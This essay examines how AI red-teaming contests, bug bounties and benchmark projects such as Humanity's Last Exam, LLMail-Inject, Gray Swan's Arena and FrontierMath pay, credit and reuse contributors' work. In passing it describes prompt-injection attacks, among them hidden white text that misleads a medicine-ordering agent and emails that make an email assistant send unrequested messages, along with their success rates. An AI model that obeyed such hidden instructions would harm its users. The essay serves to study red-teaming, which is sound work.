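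### Rejection in crowdwork and bug bounties

Clients on Amazon's Mechanical Turk could reject a worker's completed task, pay nothing and keep the work. The researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman asked workers to write a bill of rights, and about half of those who answered complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections. Irani and Silberman then built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers rate clients for communication, generosity, fairness and promptness. *Turkopticon* (2013) describes how the extension showed these ratings to other workers choosing tasks.

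Turkopticon helped other workers avoid a bad client and gave clients some reason to protect their reputations, but it couldn't reverse a rejection. AI testers could use something similar if hosts let them discuss how their work was judged. An NDA like the one for OpenAI's biology bounty would probably rule out an honest review.

In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis and colleagues (2016) studied 437 comments that workers posted about Mechanical Turk's participation agreement. Some clients rejected work dishonestly, but unclear instructions, badly designed tasks and technical errors also caused unfair rejections. Workers shared information about clients, chose safer tasks and avoided clients who were new to the platform. A nonprofit running its first contest might lose good testers because it is new, even if it intends to treat them well.

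People who comment on an agreement are more likely than others to have a grievance, so these comments can't show how often unfair rejection happens, but they are better evidence of what causes it. McInnis and colleagues suggested returning rejected work to workers so they can fix it, which is essentially what the DEF CON judges did with Shea-Blymyer's eight prompts.

Bug hunters, who look for software flaws in return for bounties, have related complaints. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, which produced 54 factors. In another survey, 159 hunters rated the factors, and the team also interviewed 24 hunters. Money and learning were the most important benefits. The biggest challenges were communication problems, such as unresponsive companies and disputes. Hunters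 distinguished between programs mainly by scope, meaning what each program allows people to test.

Earning a reputation was one of hunters' least important motives, so points on a profile may do little to make up for an unpaid report. But McGregor and colleagues found that reputation motivated some people at DEF CON, because Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the reports, gives people with a better record access to more of its bounties. Prompt replies and clear reasons would address hunters' main complaint more directly, and they require only the host's time.

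### More reports than people can judge

Hosts now lack the time to judge submissions. The DEF CON judges worked nonstop all weekend to assess 200 reports by hand, according to CSET (2024). In the first half of 2026, curl received more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se) that the reports took up almost all his days and that his wife had become concerned about his working hours. In late October, he said about ten new reports were arriving each day.

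Each report takes hours or days to assess, according to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). At three hours each, ten reports a day would take each member of a seven-person team more than four hours a day, weekends included.

The curl project's bug bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. In earlier years over 15% of submissions were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people submitted AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but LWN, a news site covering Linux, reports that people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

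curl ended its bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for made-up reports. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on March 1 without the money. One complaint in daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) was that GitHub gave the team no way to publish rejected reports. Submissions had dropped substantially by then, but they soon rose again.

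The new reports were much better. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) describes AI-assisted reports as typically accurate but too wordy, and says ignoring them would leave users vulnerable. Many of the reports described real but minor flaws, some of which would almost never affect anyone. People running the same tools found the same flaws. The October switch to public handling was meant to spread the work among more people, though it would give attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws.

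In March 2026, Google began requiring "higher-quality proof" for some reports to its open-source reward program. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes Google's statement but describes the change as a ban on AI-generated submissions. On October 1, Google stopped accepting new product reports to the program, which pays $100 to $31,337. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain, and still has to judge the reports it had already received. It promises an update in early 2027, but no reopening date.

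HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty in spring 2026. Since 2012, the program had paid more than $1.5 million, including curl's rewards, for flaws in open-source software. CSO Online (2026) reports that 80% of the money went to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne said this balance needed to change because AI was helping people find flaws faster. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, then paused its own bounty because it lacked funding.

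By October, curl was receiving mostly accurate reports without paying for them, while Google, which did pay, was receiving mostly invalid ones. Cash may attract more people who submit whatever a tool produces. But ending payments didn't keep the volume of reports down for long at curl, and it penalizes honest reporters too.

These closures have generally not spread to AI testing programs, and OpenAI has raised its security bounties. But a jailbreak report can take even longer to judge than a software report, because the judge may have to run the attack many times and then decide whether the result is harmful.

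### Filters and newcomers

An entry fee would stop some careless reports. At curl's old confirmation rate of 15%, a $20 fee per report would come to about $133 per confirmed report. The fee would be trivial for a professional in California but a serious expense for a student in Dhaka. Stenberg decided against a fee partly because it would put off people with real findings, and because international payments and refunds would create more work.

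A host that charged a refundable deposit would have to return it unless a report was dishonest, and people would then dispute that judgment as well as the rejection. Keeping the deposit after every rejection would punish people who report in good faith. One such person suggested a deposit in a mailing-list message preserved in curl (2025), after reporting problems that turned out not to be security issues.

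Reputation requirements are harder on newcomers. Before its bounty closed, Node.js set a minimum score on HackerOne's Signal, which measures the quality of a person's past reports, according to the related announcements in Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Ruth has no past reports. A high score for finding software flaws also wouldn't show that someone understands medicine, so an AI company that relied on such scores could filter out the specialists it most needs. An unfair rejection also does more damage if it lowers a score that the reporter needs for the next program.

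A reputation system can help protect against dishonest contributors. At DEF CON, judges checked several reports and found that the participants' arguments didn't match their data. McGregor and colleagues would have blocked those participants in a commercial program. A newcomer could start with a few trial reports and lose access only for dishonesty, not for being wrong.

Proof requirements are easier to justify because they concern the finding. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp increase in reports that don't show real security impact, including many without a working example. It is reasonable to ask Ruth for her prompt, the agent's reply and the number of successes, but less reasonable to ask her to run hundreds of trials, particularly if she can't write code and the contest forbids automation. Most of the reports accepted at DEF CON came through a simple web page, which took much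 less work to use than the programming tool. A host could ask for ten trials and run another ninety itself.

Requests for proof can also become intrusive. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 779 paid tasks, nearly all on RentAHuman, a site advertised as a place where AI agents can hire people. About 31% asked for proof of identity and 37% for a photograph. These were mostly not AI tests, and the study covers what the listings requested, not what workers provided. But identity checks can drive away people with good reason to stay anonymous, and they don't show whether an attack works. A host may need a winner's name to pay a prize, or to vet someone for biology tests, but it rarely needs the name to judge an ordinary jailbreak.

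A limit on the number of reports seems to do the least harm. curl allows each contributor two open proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. If an AI bounty applied the same limit to flaw reports, it would barely affect Ruth, who has one finding, but would stop someone from submitting 200 unchecked ones at once. Skilled testers would have to wait, so the host could raise their limit as their reports proved reliable. People could still open extra accounts, as they did at curl.

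AI can also help with judging. HackerOne now offers AI agents that check incoming reports, and its chief executive has warned against dismissing AI-written reports outright, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Software that repeats an attack a hundred times could be fairer to Ruth than a tired person who tries it twice. But it might reject an unusual attack because it can't set up the right conditions, so a person should review rejections where the reporter supplied working evidence.

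A host could estimate how many good reports a filter turns away by sending a random 5% of the rejected reports to a human judge, without telling the judge which reports the filter had rejected. If many were valid, the host would know that the filter was too strict and could pay the people who had submitted them.

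## Credit for contributors

If the judges accept Ruth's attack, the host can give her credit as well as money. Credit costs the host very little, but it may be worth more to her than the prize, or worth nothing, depending on what it records and who reads it.

### What each kind of credit is worth

A high place on a leaderboard impresses other contestants and the firms that recruit from it, provided they know what the ranking measures. In Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge, only speed separated the top five, so the person who came fifth may have been as skilled as the winner but had less free time.

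Gray Swan also runs a weekly series, the Proving Ground, that rewards people mainly with credit. Every Wednesday it sets four new target behaviors, which contestants can try to elicit from as many as 24 models for 10 points a break. The first person to elicit all four from a model earns "special recognition and bragging rights". Contestants also earn "verified credentials" on a public profile for successful breaks, and the company says these can lead to paid security work.

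A verified record is worth more than a line Ruth types on her own résumé, because an employer can check it. But the employer has to look closely, since parts of the profile show persistence more than ability. People also get a skill label for each behavior they attempt, whether or not they succeed, and rewards for taking part week after week.

An interview can be worth more than any of the prizes, but only to someone who wants the job, and Ruth may be happy to remain a pharmacist.

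Researchers care more about papers. Universities and funders use authorship to judge people, and a named acknowledgment doesn't count as a publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose authorship rules many journals follow, notes in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* that authorship has financial as well as academic implications. Group authorship falls between acknowledgment and individual authorship. The group's name appears beside those of the individual authors, and its members may be listed elsewhere in the paper.

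### Humanity's Last Exam

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could earn both authorship and cash. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, asked experts for questions that the best AI models couldn't answer. The Center for AI Safety's call, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper, and those with more accepted questions would be listed higher.

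The hosts strongly encouraged contributors to have at least five years' experience in a technical job or to be PhD students or above, because undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy. Each question had to be original, hard to look up and unrelated to weapons or virology, with an answer that other experts would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* made the judges' decisions final.

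Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that the 2,500 questions in the final public set came from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. The project's website first tried each question on several leading models. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. There were more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to reviewers with graduate degrees.

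Contributors needed only one accepted question to be named as authors, and they didn't have to help write the paper. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions won no prize, so authorship was the only reward for most accepted questions.

The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) named contributors in order of how many questions they had in the exam. It listed late contributors and auditors separately, and many people chose to remain anonymous. *Nature* published a revised version in January 2026. Its byline names only the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. The members' names come at the end, where late contributors follow the original ones without a break.

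### Wrong answers and the bounty for finding them

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam checked whether questions followed the guidelines, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. A wrong answer key could even help a question get accepted, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. The contributor could then earn authorship, and perhaps a prize, for a question with a wrong answer key.

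FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, later examined the biology and chemistry questions and concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. When the organizers checked the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. That figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. The organizers estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, or about 385 questions. Some of these may be real disputes among experts, but even the lower figures are high for an exam.

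The hosts also ran a bounty for major errors until March 21, 2025. Under the terms Scale AI published, people had to report errors through a single form, and anyone who posted a question or an error publicly was disqualified. If several people found the same error, the first to report it had priority. The hosts alone decided which reports were valid and did not guarantee a reward, however serious the error.

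The terms on credit were just as one-sided. Reporters gave the hosts a permanent right to publish their first and last names. The hosts promised a public list of the reported bugs, but didn't promise to publish the reporters' names. Someone could therefore correct an error and get no recognition, while the person who made it became an author under a clear rule. However, the *Nature* paper counts "contributing to dataset refinement" as a way into the consortium, so some of the people who found errors may have become authors too.

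### What contributors thought of the deal

The mathematician cesaregardito, in *Humanity's last exam*, gives three reasons for joining: the prizes and co-authorship "on a big paper", an impression that the hosts wanted good questions more than many questions, and a convenient website that tested each question on up to five models. The models solved most of the master's-level problems and failed at all reliably only on obscure results from the mathematician's doctoral field. The mathematician spent weeks on this, and the exam included two of the questions. The site apparently kept no record of unsuccessful questions, so contributors couldn't show how much they had tried.

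In the post *Humanity's Last Exam*, another contributor, hynwprk, reports having 14 questions accepted and winning $500. The contributor also celebrates a lower Erdős number, the number of co-authorship steps between someone and the mathematician Paul Erdős. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an economist who won authorship but no prize was glad to have "my name on an important paper". The economist adds that the prize pool seemed incredibly generous until Scale AI sold a 49% stake to Meta for $14.8 billion.

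The publication of *Humanity's Last Exam* in *Nature* surprised some of its co-authors. The economist had assumed that it would remain a working paper, and wrote in Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature* that it made sense not to keep hundreds of co-authors informed. However, another project of that size, to which the economist also belonged, was keeping its co-authors informed while *Nature* considered its paper. A contributor of two questions on transportation engineering recalls in *Humanity's Last Exam has been Published on Nature. An Unexpected Consortium Authorship* having "absolutely no idea" that the organizers planned a paper, and learning of the authorship by email after publication.

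Both were pleased, but the email would have been less welcome to someone who disagreed with the paper or didn't want a public connection with Scale AI. The original call described co-authorship as optional, and Phan and colleagues say they contacted everyone who qualified. The transportation contributor submitted in 2025, after the first deadline, so may have missed that message.

### How citizen science credits volunteers

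Citizen science projects have credited volunteers in several ways. Hanny van Arkel, a volunteer on Galaxy Zoo, noticed a strange object in a telescope image. Astronomers named it Hanny's Voorwerp and made her a co-author of several papers about it. Foldit is a computer game in which people work out the shapes of proteins, and a 2010 paper credited "Foldit players" as a group. In a similar game, Eterna, volunteers propose designs for RNA molecules and vote on which ones a laboratory should test. Some Eterna papers list the participants as a group author and name many of them in an appendix.

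These projects are exceptions, and Ward-Fear, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Authorship Protocols Must Change to Credit Citizen Scientists*, blame authorship rules. The ICMJE requires every author to contribute substantially to the work's design or data, help draft the paper or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that any doubts about its accuracy are investigated. A volunteer who records snails may supply essential data but is unlikely to have the time or training to revise the manuscript.

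They propose letting a named group be a co-author if the project couldn't have succeeded without it and its members want the credit. They had tried this in northern Australia, where the Balanggarra Rangers, who represent the region's Indigenous traditional owners, made up half of a team studying how to protect predators from toxic cane toads. Choosing a few rangers as authors would have been arbitrary and culturally insensitive, so the scientists negotiated with two journals to add the whole group. Citation software then shortened the name to "B. Rangers". Google Scholar dropped a volunteer group altogether from the citation for a paper about snails in California.

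Ward-Fear and colleagues concede that group credit is "generic" and doesn't advance anyone's career the way individual credit can. That drawback matters more to a 25-year-old who wants to work in AI than to a retired birdwatcher.

Sandin, Baard and colleagues (2024), in *Authorship and Citizen Science*, think authorship rules are often less to blame than the scientists who apply them. The ICMJE says that everyone who makes a substantial contribution should get the chance to review, draft and approve the paper. A scientist who never sends volunteers a draft can't fairly exclude them for not revising it. This applies most clearly to the few people who do most of the work, such as the seven of 2,433 participants who did about 94% of the tagging on a Danish site for old photographs of Copenhagen.

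### Whether one question or one break makes an author

One question is 0.04% of the public set of Humanity's Last Exam, which is hard to call a substantial contribution on its own, although the exam wouldn't exist without all the questions together. Most contributors probably didn't revise the paper, and at least two didn't know about the *Nature* version until it was out, so they can't have approved it. Contributors were accountable to some extent, but only for their own questions. When someone reported an error in a question, the organizers consulted its author if they thought it appropriate.

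Read strictly, the ICMJE criteria would exclude at least some members of the consortium, although Ward-Fear and colleagues say that *Nature*'s journals follow them. Anyone whose question was a substantial contribution should have had the chance to comment on the final draft, and the usual reward for a lesser contribution is an acknowledgment. The organizers' best defense is that they promised authorship before anyone did the work, and breaking that promise would have been worse than stretching a rule. Some editors also find the criteria too rigid. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* calls them "not always practical".

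A single find can be enough for authorship when the paper is about that find, as with van Arkel's object. If Ruth had discovered that hidden text on supplier pages fools medicine-ordering agents, a company publishing a study of that attack should invite her to help write it. The same attack would not be enough for authorship of a contest paper that includes it among thousands of others.

The papers on Gray Swan's recent contests treat participants' attacks as data. Contestants in the 2025 challenge could get individual recognition through the public leaderboards and, for the leaders, fast-tracked interviews. If Gray Swan had used the co-authorship rule from Humanity's Last Exam for the contest behind its Frontier Hazard Tracker, all 1,179 people who made at least one break would have qualified as co-authors, about as many as the exam has.

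That would be generous, but readers learn little about what someone did from seeing their name among 1,179. Sandin and colleagues' point about the busiest volunteers suggests a better rule for contests. A few people can produce most of the attacks, as they did in Anthropic's early study. A host could invite them to review the draft and become individual authors, and list everyone else who agrees to be named in the acknowledgments. The Indian Society for Ecological Economics, whose journal policy adapts the ICMJE's, allows such a group acknowledgment and asks authors to specify what the group did.

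Contributor-role statements, which set out who did what, would help too. Many journals use a standard list of roles called CRediT. A role statement can record that Ruth found an attack without implying that she wrote or approved the paper. The statement in *Nature* says only that consortium members submitted accepted questions, refined the dataset or helped with evaluations. It doesn't identify who did which, so a person with 14 questions gets the same description as a person with one. The organizers had collected a name with every question, so they could have published a count for each contributor who agreed.

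A hiring committee that counts papers may never read even a precise statement, and the statement doesn't settle who is responsible for the work. Sandin and colleagues imagine a paper with 2,000 birdwatchers as a group author, some of whom turn out to have invented their sightings. Punishing all 2,000 would be absurd. They consider making volunteers responsible only for their own contributions, which would suit red teaming well because Ruth can vouch for her white text but not for the paper's statistics.

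### Secrecy, pseudonyms and borrowed methods

Contributors often can't show the work they want credit for. Proving Ground contestants have to keep their jailbreaks private until 30 days after an event ends, and Gray Swan may disqualify them if they try to identify the anonymized models. A contestant may therefore be able to prove that she broke 20 models without being able to say which ones, and contributors who sign an NDA may be able to disclose even less.

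Humanity's Last Exam dealt with this problem well. The hosts kept some questions secret so that they could tell if a model had memorized the public ones, but the writers of secret questions were still eligible for prizes and authorship. Without revealing the questions, hynwprk can say that two of their 14 accepted questions are private. A red-teaming host could do the same by giving Ruth a dated certificate that states the flaw's type and severity and confirms that the judges accepted it. For a dangerous biological jailbreak, the host might have to leave out the type of flaw, which would make the certificate less impressive.

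Real names are usually worth more to an employer, but they carry risks. A tester may have written racist abuse to see whether a model would join in, and search results won't always show the context. Sandin and colleagues mention a study of prison life in which prisoners and former prisoners worked as researchers. Naming them as authors could have exposed them to stigma. Mathematicians in the Polymath project, who solve problems together online, publish under a shared pseudonym, D. H. J. Polymath. The shared name credits the collaboration but doesn't help any one of them get a job.

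A lasting individual pseudonym seems better for red teamers. Ruth could build a record under one, and the platform could confirm to an employer, at her request, that the record was hers. The host would still know her real name if it needed it to pay her. Whether to publish her name should be her choice, and the error bounty took that choice away by claiming a permanent right to publish people's names.

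It is also hard to decide who deserves credit for a method. Suppose another contestant was the first to hide instructions in white text, and Ruth adapted the trick to medicine orders. If the prize for each model went to the first person to break it, the person who had the idea might not be rewarded. The economist's son came up with the idea of asking models to calculate hyperfactorials, which are very large products. Every model failed, but the judges ruled that the method was too simple.

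A host could ask entrants to name any earlier attack they built on, and then credit its inventor. People would hide what they borrowed if admitting it reduced their prizes, so the host should not reduce prizes for it. Credit is easier to share than money. If ten people independently find the same flaw, a host with one $500 prize may have to choose between them, but it can credit all ten.

### When credit can replace money

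Authorship is an odd form of compensation because it is supposed to show readers who did the work and who answers for it. Ruth should be an author if she meets the criteria, even if the host has already paid her. Making her an author in place of a fee when she doesn't meet them misleads readers. Lesser forms of credit shouldn't depend on payment either. A crowdworker who earned $20 an hour still wrote the attacks, and a paper that uses them should say that crowdworkers wrote them.

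Some hosts offer contributors credit instead of money, and some contributors benefit from it. Earth Anderson, a PhD candidate in history, became a co-author of Humanity's Last Exam and the subject of a University of Arkansas article, *History Graduate Student's Submission to 'Humanity's Last Exam' Among Top Contributions*. Merton College, Oxford, published a similar article, *Dr Henry Tang Contributes as Named Author to AI Project*. Articles like these show that universities value the credit, but not that it got anyone a job, and a hiring committee may discount a paper with about a thousand authors. Still, a student who spent a few evenings on a question, learned something about AI and got a line on a CV probably made a good bargain.

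The same offer is worth much less to people who label data for a living, for whom credit is a decent addition to wages but a poor replacement. Annotation jobs seldom depend on publications. The Bangladeshi platform workers whom Rahman and Sultana interviewed often couldn't show finished work in a portfolio, let alone claim authorship. Annotators also have rent to pay every month, while a paper may take more than a year to appear, as the *Nature* version did.

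Credit is a fair substitute for pay only if the contributor can use it and afford to wait for it. The host should say in advance exactly what a contributor has to do to earn it, as the call for Humanity's Last Exam did. It could also ask past contributors whether the credit has helped them get paid work. If hardly any can name a case, the host should stop advertising credit as a path to a career and put more money into the prizes.

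## What becomes of submitted prompts and questions

After the contest ends and Ruth receives her prize and certificate, the host still has copies of her white text and every earlier version that failed, along with a record of everything the agent did in reply, and she may never learn what happens to them.

### What a host can do with an attack

Most obviously, the developer can fix the agent and keep Ruth's attack as a test for later versions. The developer may also train the model on her attack so that it learns to ignore orders hidden in web pages, or train a separate filter to catch them. A security firm could sell that filter to other companies. The host could also publish the attack or sell it as part of a collection.

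Ruth may welcome some of these uses and dislike others. She presumably wants the clinic's agent fixed. If a firm sells a filter trained on her attack, that may also make clinics safer, but the firm will keep earning money from her work long after she has received her prize.

In LLMail-Inject, a contest organized by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, contestants wrote emails to try to make a simulated email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. The organizers told entrants at sign-up that they would publish the data. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different prompts. The organizers released all of them, along with the contest's software. The published records identify each team only by a number, but several people who submitted winning attacks are co-authors of the paper.

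The organizers began reusing the attacks before the contest was over. The contest ran in two phases, from December 2024 to February 2025 and from March to April 2025. Between phases, the organizers built a blocklist from the first phase's attacks and paraphrases of them, and contestants in the second phase had to get past it.

The organizers later replayed attacks on other models. Fewer than 5% of the attacks in older benchmarks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, but 32% of the replayed attacks did, and 47% succeeded against GPT-5 mini. They also had GPT-5.4 sort the successful second-phase attacks into 12 families, and used those families to generate 500 new attacks. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2.

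Those 500 attacks came from contestants' ideas, but no contestant wrote them. Other people can now use the published data in the same way. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend about 29,000 of the prompts for training software that detects attacks, and a company could then sell that software.

### Licenses, assignments and consent

A license gives someone permission to use a work while its writer keeps the copyright. A narrow license might let the host use Ruth's text only to test and repair one agent, while a broad one might let it use the text for any purpose, forever, and pass the same right to sponsors or customers. If the license is exclusive, even Ruth may be unable to let anyone else use the text.

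The Creative Commons license CC BY lets anyone reuse a work, including commercially, if they credit its creator. CC BY-NC adds a ban on commercial use. With CC0, creators give up their rights as far as the law allows. People who choose one of these licenses can stop offering it later, but they can't take back permission from someone who already has a copy and follows the conditions. The conditions matter only where the user needs permission, so if a country's copyright law lets companies train AI on a work without asking, a noncommercial license won't stop them there.

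A copyright assignment goes further because the writer hands over ownership. The new owner can publish the work, license it or sell it, and the writer may need permission to reuse her own words.

Copyright is an odd fit for attacks on AI systems, since it protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea. Ruth's single line may be too short to qualify for protection. Even if it does, a company could write a different line that uses the same trick. The terms she accepted when she signed up therefore matter more than who owns the text. An NDA can cover ideas as well as text, so it may restrict her more than an assignment would.

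Data-protection law gives people another set of rights, but only over information about them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Ruth's attempts are probably personal data for as long as the host stores them under her account. She can ask for a copy and, in some circumstances, have them deleted or object to how the host uses them. The host must tell her what it uses them for and generally can't later use them for an incompatible purpose, although research gets more leeway. If the host relies on her consent, she can withdraw it, but that doesn't make the earlier use unlawful.

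These rights end if the host removes everything that could identify Ruth, which is easy to do with a line about medicine orders. The host can then keep the attack and train on it. Data-protection law protects Ruth's privacy well, but it gives her little say over what happens to her work.

### Who received the attacks from one contest

Participants in Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. According to Dziemian and colleagues, each partner lab received the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything.

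The public received the testing software and 95 successful attacks on Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers can't see the larger set of 2,679 attacks, but they can ask Gray Swan to test a model on it.

The 95 public attacks are about 1% of the successful ones. Gray Swan chose attacks that hadn't worked on any of the closed models (those that people can't download). That made them fairly safe to publish, but also a poor guide to the attacks that work on the models most people use.

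Splitting up the attacks by lab makes commercial sense because no company wants its rivals to have a list of its weaknesses. But some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, while the reverse wasn't true. A lab with a less robust model might therefore learn most from attacks on its rivals' more robust models, but it doesn't receive those attacks.

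Gray Swan could fix this without giving away anyone's secrets. It tested attacks on all 13 models after the contest, so it could send each lab the ones that worked on its own model, even if the contestant had first aimed them at a different one. The two government institutes could also warn labs. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own security measurements and advise on the design of future contests. Both are good uses, but a lab wouldn't learn that it has a problem from these alone.

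Contestants may also care who receives the attacks they submit. Someone who is happy to help Anthropic fix a model might not want a foreign government to have everything they tried, while someone else might trust the government more than the company. A list of recipients on the sign-up page would let both decide whether to take part.

### Gray Swan's promise about training

In March 2025, Gray Swan told entrants on its agent challenge page that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks". It added that entrants were helping the labs secure their models and helping the UK institute with its safety research.

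The company's general terms were broader. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (last updated July 8, 2024) let users keep ownership of what they typed but allowed the company to use it to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The promise on the challenge page might count as such an agreement. The Arena also has its own general terms, so the company-wide terms may not have covered contestants' attacks at all, and few people would work out which terms applied before entering a contest.

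By 2026 Gray Swan was selling two products that could benefit from such attacks. Cygnal monitors a customer's AI systems and blocks attacks as they happen. Shade automatically attacks a customer's systems to find their weaknesses. On May 28, 2026, the company announced that it had raised $40 million from investors. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) writes that the Arena had produced more than a million high-quality attack records, which the company was using to train the models behind Cygnal and Shade.

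Gray Swan's website makes similar claims. *Your AI Systems Will Misbehave* describes Cygnal as "trained on the attacks that reliably work against the latest frontier models", and *Research-First AI Security* says the Arena "powers everything we do".

Gray Swan trains its products on attacks from the Arena, but it hasn't identified which contests they came from. It may have kept its promise by leaving out the 2025 challenge. That challenge accounts for 1.8 million of the more than three million attempts the company now advertises, so the rest could have supplied a million without it. The company may also have changed its policy for later contests and told those entrants. But people who entered in 2025 can't tell whether their attacks helped train Cygnal. Gray Swan could clear this up by listing the contests it used.

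What happens to submitted attacks matters partly because they are valuable. Wing Venture Capital, which co-led Gray Swan's $40 million funding round, calls what the Arena's community has produced over time "the defensible asset" in *Investing in Gray Swan*. Gray Swan also sells to labs, and its *Test Safety at Scale* tells them that they can cite the Arena's findings in regulatory submissions and in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. The same successful attack can therefore help Gray Swan sell tests to labs and filters to other customers, such as banks.

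The investors were also paying for the company's researchers, software and customers, so the $40 million is a bad measure of what contestants are owed. It does suggest that their attacks still had value after the contest.

### FrontierMath

People who write questions can also find that their work has gone somewhere they didn't expect. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished math problems so hard that models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The more than 60 mathematicians who contributed signed NDAs and agreed not to email the problems or put them into common online writing tools, so that no AI company could get them by accident.

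On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on the benchmark. The same day, Epoch AI publicly acknowledged for the first time that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but it did not yet say that OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions.

A contractor on the project then complained online that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) reports that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said that OpenAI's contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

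Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. For those, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

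Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI in public, but the contract didn't stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for their work. It told only some of them, and it acknowledged that it should have been more systematic.

The mathematicians had several reasons to care, even if OpenAI never trained on the problems. A developer with the whole test can run it on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, so the test helps it build a more capable model. Someone who joined to give the public an independent measure of AI progress might not have wanted to speed up one company's progress. An OpenAI researcher later wrote that the company hadn't trained on the problems or used them to guide the development of o3. That may well be true, but the mathematicians couldn't check it, and one of them said that even a written promise would have been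 hard to verify.

The secrecy was also one-sided, because a mathematician couldn't email a problem to a colleague, while the sponsor whose models it would test had the solution. If contributors had known this, they could have refused or asked for more money. Epoch AI had advertised $300 to $1,000 per problem, which might have seemed less generous from a company as rich as OpenAI.

Epoch AI has since promised to make information about industry funding and data access available to the public, and to future contributors before they take part. It also began contacting existing contributors individually to answer their questions. The new policy takes almost no effort and should be standard, but it could do little for existing contributors because OpenAI already owned their problems.

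### Soohak

Soohak, a Korean benchmark whose name means "mathematics", had a clearer sponsor and stricter terms. South Korea's science ministry funded it to help judge a competition among teams building national AI models. *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark*, Nova-Math's call for questions, named the ministry in its first sentence and offered $36 for an easy question, $72 for a medium one, $326 for a hard one and $3,623 for a research-level question that current AI couldn't solve.

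When contributors to *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uploaded a question, they confirmed that they had written it without AI and granted some rights to it. If the organizers accepted it, contributors had to sign an NDA and transfer all rights to the question, the solution and the source files before they could be paid. They couldn't reuse, republish or adapt the question afterwards. In return, they could choose money, authorship of the paper or both.

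The five highest earners, mostly professors, received $68,000 in total. The five people who submitted the most questions, all students, sent in 434, most of which went into the easiest category. At $36 each, those questions would earn the group $15,624 in total. Part of the difference is fair, since a research-level question often took a day or more to write, while many easier ones were variations on existing contest problems. But the organizers demanded the same complete transfer of rights whether they paid $36 or $3,623.

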